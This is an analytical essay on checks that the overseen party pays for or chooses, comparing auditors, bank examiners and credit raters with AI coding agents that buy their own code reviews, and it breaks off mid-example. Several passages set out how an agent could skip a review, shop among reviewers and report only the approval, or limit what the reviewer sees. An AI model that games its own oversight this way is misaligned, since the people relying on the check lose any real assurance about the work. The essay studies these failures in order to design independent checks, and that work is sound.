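# When the Checked Party Pays For or Chooses Its Own Checks

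## What it means to pay for or choose one's own check

Oversight often depends on a check that the overseen party buys. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, sellers of bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and AI companies hire outside firms to test their models. AI systems can now be in the same position themselves, because they increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision, and some can spend money. In all these cases the overseen party pays for the check, picks who performs it, or decides whether it happens, and others must judge how far to trust the result.

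A shop owner might ask an AI coding agent to build the part of a website that takes card payments. The most important requirement is that the site must not charge a card twice if a payment times out and the customer tries again. The agent has a budget of, say, $20 for computing and outside services. It writes the code and some tests, and the tests pass. Now it must decide whether to spend part of the remaining money on a review. One reviewing service costs ten cents and reads the code for obvious mistakes. Another costs three dollars and simulates dropped connections, the usual cause of double charges. The agent can buy either, both or neither, and then tell the owner that the work is done.

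The owner is the *principal*, the party the agent acts for. The agent is the *checked party*, and the reviewing service is the *checker*. A principal can also be someone who relies on the check. An investor who reads a bond rating usually has no contract with the rating agency, and a bank's depositors never meet the bank's examiners.

Principals need checks because they cannot see the work, or because watching it closely enough would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the standard economics of this situation to AI agents. Economists separate hidden information (the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not) from hidden action (the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking the job). Both are common with AI agents. An agent's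 working memory holds material that its supervisor never reads, nobody can easily infer its reasons from its internal parameters, and it typically reconstructs its explanations after the fact.

In their worked example, an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. Hard work adds $500 to the expected value of a find, but a miner on a flat wage gains nothing from the extra effort. A large enough bonus for good finds solves the problem, because the employer can see the gold even without seeing the effort.

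When an agent delivers code to a shop owner, the owner can't tell by looking whether it is sound or will double-charge one customer in a thousand. The owner therefore relies on a check, and accepts or rejects the work based on the verdict. Since a favourable verdict benefits the agent whether or not the code is sound, it matters who controls how the verdict is reached.

### Five powers over a check

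Control over a check consists of several powers, which different parties can hold. The most basic is deciding whether the check happens at all. The coding agent, for example, can skip the review and report straight to the owner. Others are choosing the checker and deciding what the check covers and what the checker may see. An agent could send the reviewing service the whole project or only the file it is surest of. Two more are setting the checker's pay, including whether it depends on the verdict, and deciding who sees the result. If a bad review goes only to the agent, the owner won't learn what it found.

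A party can pay for a check without having any say over the price, the checker or anything else, so paying is not on this list. The table shows who holds each power in four common arrangements.

| Power | Company hiring its auditor | US national bank under examination | Agent running its own tests | Agent choosing an outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the check happens | The law, for listed companies | The regulator | The agent | The agent |
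| Who performs it | The company | The regulator | The agent itself | The agent |
| What it covers and what the checker sees | Professional standards and the auditor, working from the company's records | The examiner, with access to all the bank's affairs | The agent | Mostly the agent, which sends the files |
| What the checker earns | The company and the auditor, by negotiation | The regulator sets the fee and the bank pays it | There is no separate checker to pay | The verifier names a price; the agent accepts it or goes elsewhere |
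| Who sees the result | Investors, in the published accounts | The regulator, which may publish it | Whoever the agent tells | Whoever the agent tells |

A listed company cannot skip its audit or keep the auditor's opinion from investors. But it chooses the audit firm, usually through a board committee, and can look for another one later. It also negotiates the fee. These are two of the five powers, and much of the debate about auditing is over whether those two are enough to do harm.

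A national bank also pays for its own examination but has almost no control over it. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, appoints the examiners and decides how often they come. The examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and they report to the Comptroller. If the bank has not acted on the recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the report after giving 90 days' notice. Fees from the banks cover the examiners' salaries, but the Comptroller sets those fees to meet the office's expenses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*.

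A bank also can't lower its fee by getting a kinder examiner, since it can't choose its examiner, and a bad rating raises the fee. The OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), the schedule for 2026, bases the fee on a bank's assets and adds a surcharge of 50 percent for banks with a supervisory rating of 3 and 100 percent for those with a 4 or 5, the worst ratings. The OCC's stated reason is that weak banks take more work to supervise. A bank's only remaining leverage is to leave the federal banking system, and the OCC refunds part of the half-year's fee if the bank leaves early enough in the period. Because the OCC is funded by these fees, it loses income when a bank leaves. It therefore faces a weak form of the pressure that clients put on auditors, though a bank can apply that pressure only by changing its supervisor entirely.

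### Checking oneself and choosing one's checker

In the table's two agent columns the agent holds nearly every power, so the arrangements look alike. They go wrong in different ways, however.

A self-check fails because the work and the evidence for it have the same source. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) trace how this happens with coding agents. The agent interprets the specification, then writes both the program and the tests from that interpretation. Suppose the payments agent assumes that a customer who retries a payment is still in the same login session. Its code uses the session to recognise repeat payments, and its test retries within one session. The test passes because it rests on the same wrong assumption as the code, but a customer who retries after logging in again on a phone pays twice.

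The misreading can happen without a bad incentive, but an incentive can make matters worse. If the agent's loop ends when the tests pass, any program that passes will end it, and far more programs pass a handful of tests than meet the specification. Sion and April add a simpler failure, in which the agent understands the task and writes correct code but tests only the behaviours it thought of. A later change can then break something that no test covers.

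An outside checker can help with all of this if it starts afresh. In an experiment, Sion and April found that a verifier without access to the builder's conversation caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests did. Starting afresh keeps the checker from sharing the builder's misreading, but it leaves open why the checked party chose that checker. The ten-cent service in the payments case may be honest and have its own understanding of the code, yet it still passes the double-charging bug because it never simulates a dropped connection. The agent's report that "an outside reviewer approved the code" is true, but it would read the same if the three-dollar service had done the review.

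Public descriptions of AI agents seldom make clear whether the validator is independent of the agent it checks. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly engineering notes, technical documentation and governance frameworks. Controls on agents' access to tools were clearly visible in 40 of the documents and monitoring records in 37, but only 4 clearly showed whether the validator was independent. The count covers only what developers made public, and some may separate their validators without saying so. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in detail about how the systems run, so a lack of detail is unlikely to explain the low figure. They call the resulting risk substitution, in which the system that acted also supplies the explanation, validation and statement of confidence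 that justify its action.

### Conflict of interest

None of this requires the checked party to be dishonest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, guidance for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the one the job exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. The conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on the secondary interest.

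An auditor who wants to keep a client has a conflict of interest, and so does a coding agent whose operator scores it on finished tasks and on money left over. Either may have this conflict and still do nothing wrong.

Professionals often answer a charge of this kind by pointing to their record, or by asking others to judge the decision, not their finances. The National Academies guidance gives several reasons for regulating the circumstances anyway. Outsiders usually cannot establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision is no easier, because many of the people it affects lack the knowledge to do it, and those who have the knowledge may find an error only after the damage is done. People can also be influenced without noticing, and even small gifts may be enough to influence them.

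An experimenter can put the same AI agent through the same purchase hundreds of times and count what it does, which no one can do with an audit partner. The results are evidence of how the agent behaves under test conditions, but a shop owner with one website and one report still has to rely on how the check came about.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build software for spacecraft and weapons worked out long ago what it takes for a checker to be independent. The best-known statement is IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for verification and validation, meaning the work of establishing that a product meets its specification and serves its intended use. IEEE (2005) defined independence by three parameters:

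- *Technical independence*: the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test the shared ones.
- *Managerial independence*: a separate organisation is responsible for the check. It selects what to examine, by which methods and on what schedule, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence*: an organisation independent of the developers controls the budget, so nobody can starve the check of funds or lean on the checkers through their pay.

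IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August, and it covers systems and hardware as well as software. NASA's handbook entry on the subject, *SWE-141*, has the same three kinds.

Managerial independence covers three of the five powers: scope, timing and who receives the findings. Financial independence covers pay. Technical independence is instead a quality of the checker, and a checked party that controls everything else can still hire someone who has it.

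In practice, a checker can have some of the three kinds of independence without the others. IEEE described five common forms of checking, ranging from "classical", which is fully independent in all three ways, to "embedded", in which the checkers sit with the developers, attend the same reviews and have hardly any independence. An "internal" form falls between them. The developer uses its own staff, controls their budget and can move money out of checking when development runs late. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a case of partial independence. The safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program, but it was not financially independent because part of its money for checking the software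 came from that program. However, the US Air Force told the same inquiry that the farther its verifiers sat from the developers, the later their findings arrived.

NASA now keeps several of the powers away from its project teams. It requires software verification for human spaceflight and for other large or risky projects, and its own facility does the work unless the agency approves another provider. If the agency lacks the funds to cover a qualifying project, the project must pay for the verification itself or obtain a formal waiver. Projects still have some say over scope, because the facility negotiates its plan of work with them.

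Sion and April apply the three kinds of independence to coding agents. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's orchestration loop, the program that decides which step the agent takes next, does not invoke, configure or terminate the verifier. They replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means that the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success, as it would if the verifier were rewarded when the tests pass.

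The managerial rule is the hardest to satisfy. Many coding agents can start a second copy of themselves with an empty memory and ask it for a review. That copy may be technically independent, but it fails the managerial rule because the agent decided to start it, wrote its instructions, and can replace it with another if it objects. The payments agent's three-dollar review fails in the same way. For that review to satisfy the rule, the owner's system would have to start it once the agent declared the work finished, give the reviewer the original specification, and send the verdict to the owner. Sion and April argue for this separation by analogy with critical software. Their experiment varied the verifier's context and model but did not test whether it matters who starts the verifier.

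Moving from financial to incentive independence also leaves out the question of who controls the money. A verifier with an entirely neutral objective can still do a poor job because the agent paid for only ten cents' worth of checking. When an agent has a budget, we need to ask both who controls the money and what the verifier gains.

Sion and April's rule assumes that a builder should have no hand in its own check, which is one of three positions. Supporters of this position argue that a party that controls its check can skip it (omission), try several checkers and use the most lenient (shopping), or reward a checker for lowering its standard (catering). Others would let the checked party choose and pay for its check, arguing that it knows best where its work needs checking and that a checker with a reputation to protect will stay honest. A third position would make the checker bear enough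 of the loss from a wrong verdict that it no longer gains by pleasing the client.

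## The case for letting the checked party choose and pay

Supporters of this position only need to assume that the checked party wants to be believed, not that it is honest. A company that sells shares gets less for them if investors suspect its accounts, and a firm that rents out coding agents loses customers if shop owners distrust the code. Either would waste money on a check that convinced nobody. Most of the arguments come from economists, who have also set out the conditions under which the arguments hold.

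### Paying to be watched

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, set out to explain, among other things, why managers would voluntarily hire independent auditors. Their argument starts with an owner who runs a company and sells part of it, say 40 percent, to outside investors. After the sale, each dollar she spends on a grander office costs her only 60 cents and the investors 40, so she will spend more. Investors foresee this and offer less for the shares, so the owner pays for her future extravagance when she sells.

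Suppose the company would be worth $1,000,000 if the owner took no perks, but investors expect her perks to cost it $200,000. They value the company at $800,000. If she promises in the share contract to have the accounts audited, at a cost of $30,000 to the company, and the audits limit her perks to $50,000, the company is worth $920,000. She is $120,000 richer but has given up perks that would have cost the company $150,000. If those perks were worth only $100,000 to her, she comes out $20,000 ahead. Jensen and Meckling call what she spends on such promises *bonding costs*.

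They add that it makes no difference who pays the auditor. Investors who had to hire one themselves would take the $30,000 off their offer, so the owner would bear the cost either way. If they are right, the common complaint that companies pay their own auditors is irrelevant.

The history of auditing, which Watts and Zimmerman (1983) examined in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, suggests that companies wanted audits. Britain first made company audits compulsory in 1844. The auditors reported to the directors, who passed the report on to shareholders, and the law worked badly, according to *Audit Market Investigation*, a document on the British audit market. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856. Yet by 1886 professional accountants were auditing 725 of the 943 companies on British stock exchanges whose auditors are known. In the United States, 82 percent of the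 companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange had audits by certified accountants in 1926, before federal law required any.

These figures show that companies had some reason to buy audits, though perhaps not to reassure investors. Critics of Watts and Zimmerman reply that firms also hired auditors to head off stricter regulation or get professional advice. The figures also don't measure how good the audits were.

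One weakness of the claim that it doesn't matter who pays is that it relies on Jensen and Meckling's assumptions that the audit restrains the manager equally well whoever arranges it and that investors estimate its effect correctly. Opponents deny the first assumption. Suppose an auditor picked by the owner would only limit her extravagance to $150,000. Investors who knew this would value the company at $820,000, and the owner would do better to let them pick the auditor and collect the higher price. So in a well-informed market, an owner would give up the choice of auditor if keeping it did harm. Companies have mostly kept that choice, so either it does little harm or investors cannot see the harm well enough to price it.

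Bonding also requires the owner to make her promise before investors decide what to pay. The payments agent from the earlier example has made no promise, because it decides whether to buy a review only after finishing its code. Its operator could promise to run all payments code through a simulation of dropped connections before delivery, and shop owners might pay more for that.

### Reading silence as bad news

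Even without a promise, the checked party may find it hard to keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie.

If the seller says nothing about how many apples are in the box, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that fits whatever he says, so he does best to state the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*. It works even without competitors, repeat business or a law requiring disclosure.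 Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product.

By this logic a shop owner need not insist on a review. She can treat unreviewed code as bad code, and the agents with good code will get reviews to set themselves apart. The conditions are demanding, however:

- The seller cannot lie, because the law punishes it or because he guarantees his claims.
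- Anyone can verify a claim afterwards at almost no cost.
- Making the claim also costs almost nothing.
- The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that he knows it.
- Buyers notice when something is missing and draw the right conclusion.

Even a three-dollar review breaks the third condition. Many jobs aren't worth three dollars of checking, so an agent may skip the review to save money, and others can then infer little about the code from the agent's silence. The fourth condition fails when an agent has misread the specification and believes its code is correct.

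Milgrom looked at what happens when the last condition weakens. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one he saw, so he isn't fooled, but he learns less. That result still requires him to know how many facts there are. Milgrom mentions but does not explore the case in which the buyer doesn't know this. That case matters most for shopping, because an owner who receives one favourable review cannot tell whether the agent bought one review or paid for six and discarded five.

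A certifier that sells to sellers may also prefer that not every seller's quality be revealed. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), a profit-seeking certifier designs its service so that only some sellers learn their own quality. Buyers can't tell whether a seller without a certificate has a bad product or simply doesn't know its quality, so they get only partial information. A regulator who wanted to maximize transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take.

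Grossman points to warranties where quality is hard to prove. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss gives the client information about the likely outcome that a list of past cases cannot. Buyers should be as suspicious of a partial warranty as of a partial disclosure. The agent's operator could offer to refund every double charge in the first year, so the owner would not have to judge anyone's review. Such a warranty works only if both sides can observe the failure, the buyer cannot cause it, and the seller has enough money to pay. What the agent has left of $20 is too little, so the operator would have to back the warranty.

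### Why a seller might pick a tough reviewer

*The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi 2010, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2012) shows that a checked party may prefer the toughest checker, whereas most criticism of this position rests on the fear that it will pick the softest. In the model, a seller knows whether a new product is good but cannot prove it, and picks a reviewer whose toughness is publicly known. All the reviewers are equally expert, meaning that the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's is the same for each. Tougher reviewers fail more products, both good and bad.

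If reviewers pass good products 40 percentage points more often than bad ones, the softest reviewer passes every good product and 60 percent of bad ones, while the toughest passes 40 percent of good products and no bad ones. Buyers would pay $100 for a good product and nothing for a bad one, and they initially think this one has a 30 percent chance of being good. A pass from the soft reviewer raises that to 42 percent, so the product sells for $42. A pass from the tough reviewer proves the product is good, so it sells for $100, while a fail lowers the price to about $20. A seller with a good product therefore gets $42 from the soft reviewer and $52 on average from the tough one.

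If buyers start out 70 percent confident, the order reverses, with the soft reviewer yielding about $80 and the tough one $75. Gill and Sgroi prove that the seller always chooses either the toughest reviewer or the softest. The toughest is best when buyers are sceptical and know little about the product, and the softest is best when they know a lot or already think well of it. They note that in 2003 Microsoft let the review site GameSpy preview the PC version of its game Halo, although GameSpy had put the original on a list of the most overrated games ever. Six years later, Microsoft gave the early preview of Windows 7, a familiar kind of product, to a blogger known for favouring the company.

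In this model, sellers of good and bad products both choose the tough reviewer, so the choice doesn't prove a seller's confidence. In the example, a bad product would earn $25 on average with the soft reviewer and only $20 with the tough one, but a seller who asked for the soft reviewer when good sellers wanted the tough one would reveal that his product was bad. Buyers learn from the verdict, which they can interpret because they know how tough the reviewer is.

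A shop owner who reads "an outside reviewer approved the code" lacks that knowledge. The model also assumes that the seller gets only one test and cannot try another reviewer after failing it. Even under the model's assumptions, the result is only partly reassuring, because a developer that the public already trusted would choose the softest evaluator available. Buyers who knew this would discount the evaluator's approval, but to do so the public would have to know which AI evaluators are soft.

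### Certificates for sellers and certificates for buyers

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that the natural remedy of having the buyer purchase the check can leave buyers less well informed. They compare two otherwise identical markets, one where only the seller can buy a certificate and one where only the buyer can.

In their model, suppose that 40 percent of products are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and the rest are worth $20. A good product costs $55 to make, a bad one costs nothing, and checking costs the certifier nothing. The average product is worth $52, so without certification, anyone selling a good product at that price would lose money.

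When sellers buy the certificates, every good seller gets one, so the buyer knows that any product without a certificate is bad, even if nobody examined it. The certifier can charge good sellers up to $45, their entire margin.

When buyers purchase the checks, good sellers try to show quality by asking a high price, here $60, and two-thirds of bad sellers ask the same. A buyer who sees $60 faces even odds that the product is good. She pays $20 for a check two times in three and otherwise buys without one. The certifier charges $20 because that price leads to the even odds, and buyers want checks most when they are most unsure. Stahl and Strausz call this a perverse incentive to limit transparency. The certifier still earns less from buyers, about $11 per product against $18 from sellers, so it would choose to work for sellers even if no regulator required it.

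This is a serious argument against the view that buyer-paid checking must be better, but Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier reports truthfully. They regard capture of the certifier by its client as a primary concern and set it aside because it depends on the details of each market. On credit ratings, they conclude only that seller-paid certification is better without capture, and that switching to buyer-paid certification makes sense if capture is much worse when sellers pay.

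Car parts are the market that best fits their model. Suppliers request about 80 percent of the tests on car modules, and part failures will probably expose a certifier who cheats. Buyers of AI evaluations may wait much longer to learn that a verdict was wrong.

Buyer-paid checking can also work better than seller-paid checking if someone subsidises it. When checks are cheap enough, the buyer can check just often enough to keep bad sellers honest, which costs less than certifying every good product. Stahl and Strausz apply this to consumer organisations such as Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany. Stiftung Warentest used to order test items from the manufacturers, but began buying them in shops after it caught a manufacturer tampering with the items it supplied.

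### When reputation is enough

People usually expect a paid checker to be honest because it wants to stay in business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point out that economists have long thought of reputations and brand names as private devices that keep people to their contracts where nobody else enforces them. In their model, which Rasmusen (1989) summarises in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high now to protect the profits they expect from charging more than their costs in future.

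For a checker with a client who wants a favourable verdict, the condition is simple. Let *g* be what the checker gains by pleasing the client, *p* the chance that the false verdict comes to light, and *L* the future income it would then lose. Honesty pays when

*g* < *p* × *L*.

If a checker has a 10 percent chance of exposure and 100 of future income at stake, a false verdict costs it 10 on average. It would therefore lose money by giving one to a client worth 5, but gain by giving one to a client worth 30. To deter the second, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 30 percent, or the future income at stake would have to exceed 300.

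The condition also implies a minimum number of clients. If a checker's income comes equally from *n* clients, each is worth *L*/*n*, and honesty is more profitable only if *n* is greater than 1/*p*. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the checker needs more than ten such clients.

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If a specialist evaluator earned all its income from four of them in equal shares, reputation would keep it honest only if false verdicts were discovered more than a quarter of the time. That rate seems optimistic for the verdicts that matter most. Customers complain when a shop makes them pay twice, but a wrong judgment that a model could not help someone build a weapon may go undiscovered until someone tries to build one with its help.

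An evaluator could be in a better position if it belonged to a large firm with thousands of other clients who would leave after a scandal, which would raise *L* without raising *g*. A shortage of qualified evaluators could also help, because an unhappy developer would have nowhere else to go, which would lower *g*. But a shortage conflicts with any goal of having evaluators compete. More competition makes a client's threat to leave more credible, and if it drives fees down to cost, evaluators have no future profits to protect.

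Reputation also depends on whether clients can recognise good work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, describes a trade based on reputation and personal networks, in which a large company looking for an evaluator calls one of a few recognised names. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't really tell who is able to do the work. Many evaluators also have commercial ties to companies whose systems they might evaluate. An evaluator in this market may be well known as much for its connections as for the accuracy of its verdicts.

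Services that sell cheap reviews to AI agents look safer because each of their thousands of clients is worth pennies. But if most of those agents run on the same underlying model and share a preference for reviewers who rarely object, they will start and stop using the service together, so it will in effect have one very large client. Bond issuers have paid credit rating agencies since the 1970s, and the agencies' record since then is a better guide than the formula to whether the threat works in practice.

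### Knowledge and speed

The remaining argument is that the checked party, or a private expert it hires, knows things that an outside authority does not. The payments agent may know that it guessed how retries work and was sure of everything else. If it controls the budget, it can spend three dollars on checking the part it doubts. A fixed rule that sent all code to the ten-cent service would miss the fault. But the agent could also use what it knows to keep the file it doubts from being checked.

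For AI companies, the same argument leads to private verifiers that compete under government licence. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls such arrangements regulatory markets, and the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a form of private governance for AI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version that uses "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The government decides what outcomes count as safe, and licensed expert bodies test whether AI systems achieve them. Companies that opt in get a mark of trust and more certainty about their legal position. Fathom doesn't want developers to assess themselves, so they neither set the standard nor do the testing. But in the voluntary form a company still decides whether to take part, and a marketplace implies that it can choose among verifiers.

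The case for competition rests on how fast the technology changes. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged will not work, because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law can. Competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves unreliable. One evaluator's account supports the point about rules. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds evaluations, told Fathom about a carmaker worried that an AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. Her team had to help devise a test because no standard one existed, and no legislature could have written it in advance.

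Chowdhury also said that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what counts as good. That makes sense when the client knows the product best, but it also gives the checked party a say in the standard it has to meet. Fathom would address this by having government set the outcomes and supervise the verifiers. But officials can't revoke a bad verifier's licence unless they can recognise bad verification, and the plan exists because they lack the knowledge to judge AI systems themselves. They could learn from failures in the field when harms are frequent and visible, but this works badly for rare catastrophes.

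Advocates of the knowledge argument also sometimes conclude too much from it. It is a good reason to use private experts, let them vary their methods, and ask the developer where the risks lie, but none of this requires the developer to choose its own examiner. Someone else could choose from the same list of licensed verifiers, and little of their knowledge would be lost.

Fathom limits its proposal in a similar way. It says participation should not be optional for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, because the stakes are too high. It wants the number of verifiers to grow for every kind of risk, but accepts that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks on ordinary harms to people and property better than mandatory checks on catastrophic ones.

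## The case for taking the choice away

Supporters of the opposite position would give the checked party no say in whether a check happens or who performs it. They can point to five ways that party's choice may spoil a check, most of which require neither an incompetent checker nor a lie. Three are omission, shopping and catering. In the other two, the checked party picks a test that suits it, or a checker who works for it starts to see things its way without noticing. The five have different causes, so a rule that stops one can leave the others in place.

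### Skipping the check

Suppose 5 percent of an agent's jobs contain a serious fault, and a check costing $2 catches 80 percent of faults. A fault that slips through costs the principal $1,000 and the agent $10. The check prevents these losses on 4 percent of jobs, so it is worth $40 per job to the principal and 40 cents to the agent. An agent that pays for checks with money it could otherwise keep will not spend $2 to save 40 cents. Over 1,000 jobs, the principal loses $40,000 that $2,000 of checking would have saved.

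The agent calculates correctly but counts only its own losses. It would buy the check if a missed fault cost it more than $50, because 4 percent of $50 is $2, the price of the check. The agent therefore needs to bear only a twentieth of the principal's loss. A price below 40 cents would also solve the problem. Letting the principal pay would work too, provided the agent gains nothing from leaving money unspent.

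However, an agent may skip even a free check if fixing a fault is expensive. If finding a fault saves the agent $10 but means it has to redo the work for $15, it does better not to check.

In the original example, the principal could end the omission cheaply by paying an extra $2 for any job that comes with an approval. But the agent then wants an approval and can choose where to get one.

### Trying several checkers

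Suppose three reviewing services are all honest, and each passes faulty code one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three reject a faulty piece of code 51.2 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and at least one approves it the other 48.8 percent. An agent that tries each service in turn and shows the owner the first approval therefore raises the share of faulty code that passes review from 20 percent to almost half. With ten services, the share would be 89 percent.

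Every reviewer in this example gives an honest opinion, and the agent's report of an approval is true. The agent only has to treat a rejection as a reason to ask someone else, and it can do that without suspecting that its code is faulty.

Shopping among checkers works because they disagree. If all three services run on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, a second or third opinion never differs from the first. The table shows how often faulty code gets through in each case.

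| | One checker | Best of three verdicts | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Independent errors among reviewers help a principal who sees every verdict. If she sees only the most favorable verdict, she is safer with reviewers who all make the same errors, but then she can't get a real second opinion.

A rule that agents must disclose every verdict would let the owner insist on three approvals. If she didn't insist, an agent would have little reason to buy a second opinion, so it would buy one review and the miss rate would return to 20 percent, still much better than 48.8 percent. Someone other than the agent would have to keep the list of verdicts, because an agent that can hide a rejection can also leave it off the list. The rule should also distinguish shopping for approval from repair, because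 an agent that fixes its code after a rejection and resubmits it is doing what the owner wants.

Disagreement between checkers may also explain why credit ratings became too favourable before the financial crisis of 2008. Issuers had paid for ratings for decades, so payment alone could not explain why the bias appeared when it did. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) propose that the growing complexity of the assets triggered it. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the issuer can shop among the forecasts. Issuers gain little from shopping when an asset is simple, because the agencies nearly agree about its value. The agencies disagree more about a complex asset, so the highest forecast may be far above its true value.

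For example, suppose a bond is worth $100 and two agencies are each equally likely to value it $1 too high or $1 too low. The higher of the two valuations averages $100.50. If the errors are $10 instead, it averages $105, even though each agency is still right on average.

In *Rating-Shopping* (2008), their slides on the model, Skreta and Veldkamp add that issuers who shop for ratings will prefer complex assets because these give them a wider range of ratings to choose from. Shopping therefore encourages the complexity that makes it profitable. They also argue that investors did not see the increase in complexity, since asset prices would not have risen if investors had seen it. So the bias in the model depends on investors not knowing how much the rating agencies disagree.

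*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* explains why investors often can't protect themselves by assuming that any missing rating was bad, the defence that Grossman's unravelling argument suggests. They can draw that conclusion only if they know that the issuer obtained the rating. When dealings between issuers and agencies are private, a case Milgrom left unexplored, investors can't tell whether a missing rating ever existed, so an issuer can drop a bad one without investors assuming the worst.

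*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a sender tries to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence chosen from a larger pool. The results fit the main predictions of the theory and suggest that distortion comes mainly from picking among true facts, more than from keeping quiet.

### Rewarding a lenient checker

Shopping can harm an honest checker, but catering requires a checker willing to change its verdict. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models how a rating agency might come to cater.

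The agency announces a fee, examines the bond and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that finds a bad bond must either lose the fee or call the bond good. If it calls the bond good and the bond defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the future income it expects to lose. This is the reputation condition from the previous section.

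How much an issuer will pay for a false rating depends on who reads it. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors need not be foolish, since they may be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform, or who are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds.

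A simplified version shows why the mix of trusting and sophisticated investors matters. Suppose there are 1,000 investors, and each trusting investor will pay $10 more for a bond with a top rating. Sophisticated investors will pay nothing extra once they realise the agency gives every bond a top rating. If 400 investors are trusting, a false rating is worth $4,000 to the issuer, and if 600 are, it is worth $6,000. An agency that expects a false rating to cost it $5,000 in future business will be honest when 400 investors are trusting and inflate when 600 are. In a boom, when defaults are rare, the expected cost might fall to $3,000, and the agency would inflate in both cases.

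An agency that rates everything as good leads trusting investors to overpay and gives sophisticated investors no information. In Bolton and colleagues' model, sophisticated investors then stop buying at the inflated price while trusting investors buy too much, and the market does worse than it would with no rating agencies at all.

They also find that competition can make matters worse. Two honest agencies produce more information than one, but an issuer that gets one good rating and one bad can publish the good one and withhold the bad. Under the model's assumptions, a market with one honest agency does better than a market with two. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, so the result doesn't support monopoly in general. But it is evidence against relying on more checkers to protect readers when the checked party decides which verdicts they see.

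Catering stops being profitable if few readers are trusting, if exposure is likely enough, or if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. In the model, making issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating ends rating inflation but not shopping, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer pays for. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully. If nobody can observe its effort, it will do as little as possible, so someone would have to supervise its methods.

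A service that reviews code for AI agents would be in the agency's position if it charged only for approvals. It would be in much the same position if it charged for every review but depended on repeat business from agents that came back only after it approved their code.

### Choosing the test

A checked party that can design the test has an advantage even when the checkers are honest and every result is disclosed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who must report everything he finds.

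The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but not which ones. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because most defendants are innocent. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones:

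- Of the 30 guilty defendants, it incriminates all 30.
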